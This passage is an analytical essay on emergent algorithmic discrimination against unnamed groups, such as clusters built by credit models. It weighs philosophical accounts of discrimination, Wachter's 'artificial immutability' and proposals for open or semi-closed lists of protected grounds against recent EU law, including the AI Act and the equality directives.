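The bank might answer that people in the cluster really do default more often. Mann and Matzner raise this objection themselves. On this view, a system that works well tracks differences that already exist, and any misjudgment is an individual error. Some such errors are unavoidable, and they don't amount to discrimination.

They reply that discrimination was never mainly about mistakes. Everyone wants a profiling system to be accurate, but anti-discrimination law also requires people sometimes to refrain from acting on real differences. *Differences that make a difference*, which treats profiling as a universal feature of human thinking, gives a good example. An ambitious young woman who has never considered leaving work to raise children may ask an employer not to judge her by her group. She can make this complaint even if the statistics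 about young women are accurate.

The Finnish ruling supports the reply. The tribunal prohibited the score even though, according to AlgorithmWatch, men did default more often than women. It did dispute the accuracy of using place of residence, denying that an address could show anyone's ability to pay. Accuracy is also compatible with a good deal of inequality. Eidelson (2021) points out in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* that algorithms predict bad outcomes, such as falling behind on a loan, far more often for members of socially disadvantaged groups, even when the predictions are equally accurate for everyone.

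So Mann and Matzner are right that accuracy does not rule out discrimination, but this does not show that the bank discriminates against the cluster. The bank also refuses people who have missed payments before, and hardly anyone objects. There are familiar reasons to ignore even a true statistic about sex or ethnic origin, such as a long history of exclusion that lenders would otherwise prolong. We would need a separate reason to ignore a true statistic about the cluster.

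Mann and Matzner look for a reason to object to emergent discrimination by asking what a category's existence means in society, rather than by examining the algorithm. They imagine a group of travellers whom software regularly singles out for extra screening. These travellers lose time, but they also come under suspicion as travellers, which is a different kind of wrong. That seems a good reason to object, even if the software is fairly accurate. It is harder to apply to borrowers whom a bank turns down in private and whom nobody, including the borrowers, thinks of as a group.

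### Which groups count

Philosophers disagree about this too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts with a generic definition of discrimination as disadvantaging someone because of a trait they have. Some philosophers count any trait, even having been born in a pink hospital. On that view, disadvantaging people because they belong to the cluster is discrimination, but so is disadvantaging people because they have missed payments. The definition also leaves open whether the treatment is wrong, so a lender could accept that it discriminates and still see no reason to stop.

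Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen restricts discrimination to socially salient traits, those that shape how people treat one another across many areas of life. Sex and religion are socially salient, while eye colour and star sign are not. A mix of browsing history, computer and favourite bands is not socially salient if only one bank uses it. If lenders, insurers, landlords and employers all bought scores from the same model, people with that mix would meet the same obstacle almost everywhere, though nobody they dealt with would recognise them as a group. It is unclear whether this would make the mix socially salient, because salience depends on how people respond to one another.

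A narrower view counts only groups that have suffered disadvantage in the past or are among the worst off now. This excludes the cluster if its members are otherwise no worse off than anyone else. On this view, it would also be hard to explain why the Finnish applicant won on grounds of gender and language, since he was a man who spoke the majority language. Equinet reports that the Ombudsman, Kirsi Pimiä, concluded from his case that anybody can suffer discrimination.

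Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. Whether an act demeans someone depends on what it expresses, given a society's history and conventions, and on whether the person acting has power over the victim. On her view, an employer demeans a woman by firing her for being a woman, but not by firing her for the number of syllables in her surname, however unfair that is. The bank has power over its applicants, but refusing the cluster expresses nothing about its members as a group, because the group has no public identity. It is more plausible that the travellers are demeaned, particularly if officers single them out in front of other passengers.

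Hellman's critics suspect that a demeaning message matters only because of the harm it does or the attitude of the person who sends it. If they are right, the cluster might still have a complaint based on harm. The Oxford Internet Institute's *How can we protect members of algorithmic groups* takes this approach. It accepts that a group such as "people who scroll slowly" may be neither socially salient nor historically oppressed, but argues that its members can still lose access to education, healthcare or employment.

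In Sophia Moreau's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, discrimination can fail to treat people as equals in three ways. It can keep their social group in a subordinate position, force them to make decisions with a certain trait always in mind, or deny them basic goods needed to take part in society as equals. The first hardly fits a group that society does not recognize, and the second hardly fits people who do not know they have the trait. The third could fit the cluster if its members cannot get credit anywhere, but it would fit anyone else who cannot get credit equally well, so it is less obvious why the group matters.

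The philosopher Jannik Zeiser draws roughly this conclusion. Zeiser accepts that it is discrimination when an algorithm systematically disadvantages a group, even one that means nothing to human beings, such as people born on a Tuesday. But we lack the information to tell whether any algorithmic group is systematically disadvantaged, which makes such groups difficult to protect. Zeiser would instead prevent algorithms from disproportionately disadvantaging particular individuals.

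Mann and Matzner also speak of systematic disadvantage, so the disagreement is mostly about evidence and remedies. They do not say how widespread a disadvantage must be to count as systematic. A member of the cluster loses little if another bank gives her the same loan the next day, but she is in serious trouble if every bank refuses her, and it would be just as serious if she were the only one refused. This favours Zeiser, since a regulator could recognise her problem without knowing which group she belonged to. But helping only her would let the same pattern go on excluding people who never complained.

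### Whether such groups exist

Nobody appears to have published measurements showing that an algorithm systematically disadvantages a group with no connection to a protected ground. Mann and Matzner's examples of travellers and of people with a specific browsing history, make of computer and favourite bands are hypothetical, and the people born on a Tuesday are only an illustration. The Finnish and Italian cases are real but involved grounds that the courts could name, and the evidence Eidelson describes concerns groups already known to be disadvantaged.

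A convincing study would need a lender's individual decisions and the data behind them. Researchers could search half the records for clusters of applicants with unusually high refusal rates, then check whether the same clusters also had high refusal rates in the other half. They would also have to show that the clusters did not simply consist of people from a protected group, and find out whether other lenders refused the same people.

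Once someone had found the cluster in the example above, it would be easy to confirm, because the bank's average rate would give 22 refusals among 200 people and there were 120. Finding it is much harder, because even with only 30 yes-or-no features, there are 32,480 ways to define a group by three of them, and some of those groups will have high refusal rates by chance. Real models may use far more features.

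Leese's argument could explain the lack of evidence. People who do not know they belong to a group will not complain as one, and a category that keeps changing is hard to study. But the evidence would also be missing if such groups were rare, or if they disappeared before they caused much harm.

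## How the law could protect groups created by algorithms

Members of such groups have little protection now, however common the groups turn out to be. Mann and Matzner propose changes, most of which would not depend on anyone naming the group first. They take most of these ideas from intersectional theory and the rest from post-colonial theory.

### Harms that single grounds hide

Kimberlé Crenshaw argued in 1989 that the discrimination a Black woman faces cannot be divided into a part that Black people suffer and a part that women suffer. Statistics that treat race and sex separately can therefore miss it. Suppose a company employs 100 Black women, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 white men, and dismisses 30 of the Black women, 30 of the white men and 10 from each of the other two groups. It has dismissed 20 per cent each of its women, men, Black staff and white staff. Only someone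 who looks at race and sex together will notice that Black women lost their jobs at three times the rate of white women or Black men, and in practice the data needed for that comparison may not exist.

Mann and Matzner expect profiling to make this worse, because a model with many features can single out far narrower groups than race and sex together can. They suggest that the safeguards for existing grounds should cover discrimination against some women even when a company treats most women fairly. They also want ways to prove discrimination without a direct comparison, since a group can be so specific that nobody is comparable to it, but they do not describe any.

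The EU's Court of Justice has resisted combining even two protected grounds. In *Parris* (2016), a pension scheme at Trinity College Dublin would pay a survivor's pension to a member's civil partner only if the couple had formed their partnership before the member turned 60. David Parris had turned 60 before Irish law recognised civil partnerships. He claimed discrimination based on the combination of his age and sexual orientation. The Court held that two grounds cannot create a new category of discrimination if the claimant cannot establish discrimination on either ground alone. It therefore seems very unlikely to accept a combination of unprotected traits, such as browsing history and make of computer.

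Mann and Matzner draw on four dimensions of equality that the legal scholar Sandra Fredman set out in 2016. The law should redress disadvantage, address stigma, stereotyping, prejudice and violence, give people a voice, and accommodate difference while changing the structures that discriminate. The bank that refused 60 per cent of a cluster of 200 applicants would have to reconsider those refusals under the first dimension and change its model under the last. Mann and Matzner concede that the dimension concerned with stigma applies poorly to groups created by algorithms, because people do not stigmatise a group they cannot recognise.

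Mann and Matzner think the others transfer readily, but this seems too optimistic about voice. They propose giving a say to everyone a system may affect, instead of only to representatives of certain groups, and encouraging participatory design, in which those people help shape the system. But the cluster made up 2 per cent of the bank's 10,000 applicants, so a panel of 20 applicants chosen at random would include none of its members about two times in three. Any members who did attend would not know that they had something particular to report.

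### "Other status" as a model

Mann and Matzner's most important legal proposal is to stop limiting protection to listed grounds. They suggest embracing provisions such as Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, whose list of grounds ends with "or other status". Anyone could then challenge an algorithm's decision and seek redress, whatever group they belonged to. Anti-discrimination bodies would monitor for emergent discrimination, and their officers would work more for equality in general than for particular groups.

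Article 14 is a weaker model than this suggests. The loan applicant would first have to connect the bank's refusal to another Convention right. She could not take the bank to the Strasbourg court, so she would have to complain that her country had failed to protect her from the bank. A protocol to the Convention bans discrimination more broadly, but only 20 states had ratified it by October 2020.

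The phrase "other status" also does not cover every difference between people. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022, first circulated in 2020) point out in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* that the Strasbourg court treats the listed grounds as examples and interprets "other status" in line with them. An applicant from the bank's cluster would therefore have to argue that a certain browsing history is in some way like a religion or a national origin.

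### Exclusionary invisibility

If the law dropped its lists, courts would need another way to tell which groups matter, and Mann and Matzner turn to post-colonial theory for this. They take the term "exclusionary invisibility" from Torin Monahan, who used it to describe how surveillance can marginalise people who are hardly visible and often fall outside existing protections.

Their main example is migration. Border agencies use data to decide how to handle migrants and asylum requests, which can lead to someone being sent to a detention camp. Data that would seem harmless elsewhere can have drastic consequences for migrants, who are badly placed to challenge them. If the software also sorts migrants into a category that discrimination law does not recognise, they are overlooked legally as well as socially.

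Mann and Matzner trace such practices to colonial rule, which always involved gathering data on the people governed. They warn that discrimination law can repeat the pattern by protecting some people in a way that excludes others. EU law offers a better example of this than any they give. The Race Equality Directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, and it does not affect the rules on the entry and residence of non-EU citizens. Nationality can still be part of the evidence for ethnic discrimination, but the directive does not protect a migrant whom a profile disadvantages only because of her nationality.

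For any new category, Mann and Matzner would ask whether it enforces, facilitates or legitimises this kind of invisibility. That question is useful in the case of asylum seekers, but much less so for the bank's cluster, whose members may be comfortable citizens with no shared history. The article gives no precise test for which algorithmic groups deserve protection, so a judge who accepted its whole argument would still not know whether the cluster had a claim.

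One of their proposals does not need such a test. Mann and Matzner consider audits and ethical frameworks for AI, but acknowledge that companies can use ethics to avoid binding rules. They see more promise in political oversight and legislation on which data organisations may use for profiling and which decisions they may base on it. A legislator can write such a rule without identifying any group. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, does this on a small scale by barring lenders from using social networks as a source when assessing whether a consumer can repay. A lender could not, for example, use a woman's Facebook likes to mark her down for her favourite bands, and she would not have to show that anyone shared her taste. But the legislator has to name the data in advance, and a lender that loses one source can look for another.

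### Wachter's artificial immutability

Wachter tries to supply the missing theory. Lawyers usually justify protecting a group on one or more of four grounds: its members cannot change the characteristic or should not have to, the characteristic is irrelevant to merit, the group has suffered oppression or stigma, or society recognises it as a group. Algorithmic groups typically fail most of these criteria. Dog owners, for example, chose to have a dog, and that choice is not fundamental in the way religion is. If software finds that dog ownership predicts job performance, an employer can even claim that it is relevant to merit.

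Wachter also shows that the Court of Justice has firmly refused to add protected grounds to the directives, even for people who plainly face disadvantage. It declined to add sickness in *Chacón Navas* and obesity in *Kaltoft*, although obesity can sometimes count as a disability. Given these refusals, it would be odd for the Court to protect a group such as video gamers.

Wachter argues that algorithmic groups deserve protection all the same, because their members suffer the harm that discrimination law exists to prevent. They lose access to jobs, credit and housing, and they cannot plan their lives around rules they have no power to influence. Nobody can change their age, and in practice people cannot change many of the characteristics that a model uses to group them. Wachter calls this "artificial immutability" and gives five sources of it:

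- Opacity: people do not know what data a system uses, which group it has put them in or what that group means for the decision.
- Vagueness: they receive some information but cannot act on it, as when a bank says that online behaviour counts without saying which behaviour is good.
- Instability: the model changes as it learns, or behaves unpredictably, so an applicant cannot prepare for it.
- Involuntariness and invisibility: the system relies on things people do without choosing or noticing, such as eye movements in a video interview.
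- Lack of a social concept: human language has no name for the group, such as people with similar clicking patterns, so its members cannot understand it or work out how to leave.

This gives a court something to look for in the system itself, so a claimant would not need to show a history of oppression or find other members of her group. The theory also explains why disclosure is often not enough. A job candidate who learns that an employer's software tracks her eyes still has little control over how they move.

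But artificial immutability is very common. A credit score that a machine-learning model builds from hundreds of features is likely to be opaque and vague to everyone, including the people it favours. Wachter accepts that the concept does not settle whether a decision is wrong, since a university may select for intelligence, which applicants cannot control either. Wachter relies instead on the right to reasonable inferences to decide what is justified, so a court would still have to work out what makes a criterion acceptable.

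The theory can also miss cases that seem unfair. Suppose the bank tells the loan applicant exactly how much her postcode counted against her. The rule is clear and stable, everyone knows what a postcode is, and she could in principle move. She objects that she should not have to move house to get a loan. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius report that legal scholars often reject immutability as a basis for choosing protected grounds for a similar reason: people can change their religion, but the law should not expect them to. Wachter replies that this matters less with algorithms, because the aim is only to establish that people lack control. That reply does not work for postcodes, although it does for eye movements. The theory also focuses more on what a person can control than on her group's place in society, so it is fairly close to Zeiser's proposal to protect individuals.

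### Closed, open and mixed lists

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius compare the ways legislators write discrimination laws. The equality directives have a closed list, which names every protected ground. Article 20 of the EU Charter is fully open, saying that everyone is equal before the law and naming no grounds. Article 14 of the Convention and Article 21 of the Charter list examples of grounds, and courts can add others. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius call these lists "semi-closed". Laws also differ in the justifications they allow. The directives permit only specified exceptions to most direct discrimination but accept any objective justification for indirect discrimination.

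For decisions made with AI, Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius favour a semi-closed list of grounds combined with open-ended justification. A company can easily avoid a closed list, deliberately or not, by relying on data that look harmless. A fully open rule would cover such cases, but it would also let people sue over trivial differences, such as how two types of car are taxed, and companies could not predict which distinctions they would have to defend. With a semi-closed list, a court can compare a new ground with the listed ones and require a stronger justification if it reflects similar prejudice or stereotypes. Courts could eventually treat poverty as a suspect ground. The two scholars would leave the possible justifications open because no legislator could foresee every use of AI, from online pricing to medical diagnosis.

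They imagine an electricity company that studies customers who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postcode and were born between 1981 and 1987. It finds that 5 per cent of them disappear owing an average of 1,000 euros. The company therefore demands a deposit of 1,000 euros from everyone in this group and 100 euros from other customers. If the group has the same mix of sexes and ethnic origins as the whole country, its members have no claim under the directives.

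With a semi-closed list, the drivers might make the company justify its rule. Avoiding bad debts is a legitimate aim, but the company expects to lose only 50 euros per customer in the group. A court could ask whether it is proportionate to demand a deposit of twenty times that from people who nearly all pay their bills. The company might answer that a smaller deposit would not cover the debts of those who disappear. Either way, the argument would be about the rule and its effects, and nobody would first have to prove that the drivers are an oppressed group.

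This makes the proposal more workable than either Mann and Matzner's or Wachter's, but two parts of it remain in tension. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius say a claimant would not have to connect a postcode or a make of car to a listed ground, yet they want the listed grounds to serve as a benchmark. Poverty is similar to the grounds already listed, and a postcode may be too where it tracks poverty. But a cluster that a model has built from clicking speed resembles none of them, so a court might exclude it altogether, or ask the company for little more than accurate statistics. Wachter's five sources could help, because a court could demand more of a company when its customers had no way to discover or influence the rule.

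Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius would keep the existing specific laws and have national legislators add a general clause as a safety net, rather than pass an equality law specifically for AI. People could invoke the clause in national courts against companies as well as public bodies.

### What EU law has changed since 2019

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, relies mainly on duties for the organisations that develop and use AI. Under Article 10, developers of high-risk systems, including those for recruitment and credit scoring, must examine their data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. These duties could help people who would never know they had reason to complain. But the reference to prohibited discrimination points back to the grounds the law already protects, and a developer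 can check a model's results by sex much more easily than by a combination of features that nobody has thought of. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

In *Algorithms Aren't Neutral*, Karagianni objects that regulators define the high-risk categories in advance. People who discover a new kind of harm once a system is in use have few ways to get the system reassessed. This is a particular problem for emergent discrimination, which may well occur in areas regulators did not anticipate.

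The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (13 July 2026) reviews how member states apply the Race Equality and Employment Equality directives. The Commission stresses that addressing algorithmic discrimination requires more expertise and cooperation between enforcement bodies. It confirms that neither directive provides a legal basis for recognising intersectional discrimination. The EU's Pay Transparency Directive has defined intersectional discrimination since 2023, but only as discrimination based on sex combined with other grounds that the law already protects.

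The Commission's position is closest to Mann and Matzner's on redress. It urges member states to create effective sanctions for discrimination against large groups whose members nobody can identify individually, including when AI causes it. But only Latvia, Portugal and Spain told the Commission that they saw a need to adapt their sanctions to algorithmic decision-making.

Institutional monitoring has made more progress. Two directives adopted in 2024 gave member states until June 2026 to strengthen their equality bodies, which must have the power to conduct inquiries and bring or join court cases. Member states may also let them sue in their own name in the public interest, which allows a case to start even if no victim knows what happened. But these bodies and their methods still rely on the protected grounds. Sixteen member states accept evidence from situation testing, in which two testers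 who differ in a single characteristic apply for the same job or flat. An equality body could use this method on the bank's model only if it already knew which features to vary.

EU governments have failed to extend protection even for familiar grounds. In 2008 the Commission proposed a directive against discrimination outside work on grounds of religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. It needs every member state's agreement. According to Agence Europe's *Persistent deadlock in EU Council on proposed 'anti-discrimination' directive* (2025), Germany, Italy and the Czech Republic were still blocking it that December, and Agence Europe (2026) reported in late June that the Council had again failed to unblock it. The treaty article behind the proposal covers only six grounds: sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. An EU directive against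 discrimination on any "other status" would need a different legal basis, which is a good reason to start with national legislators, as Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest.
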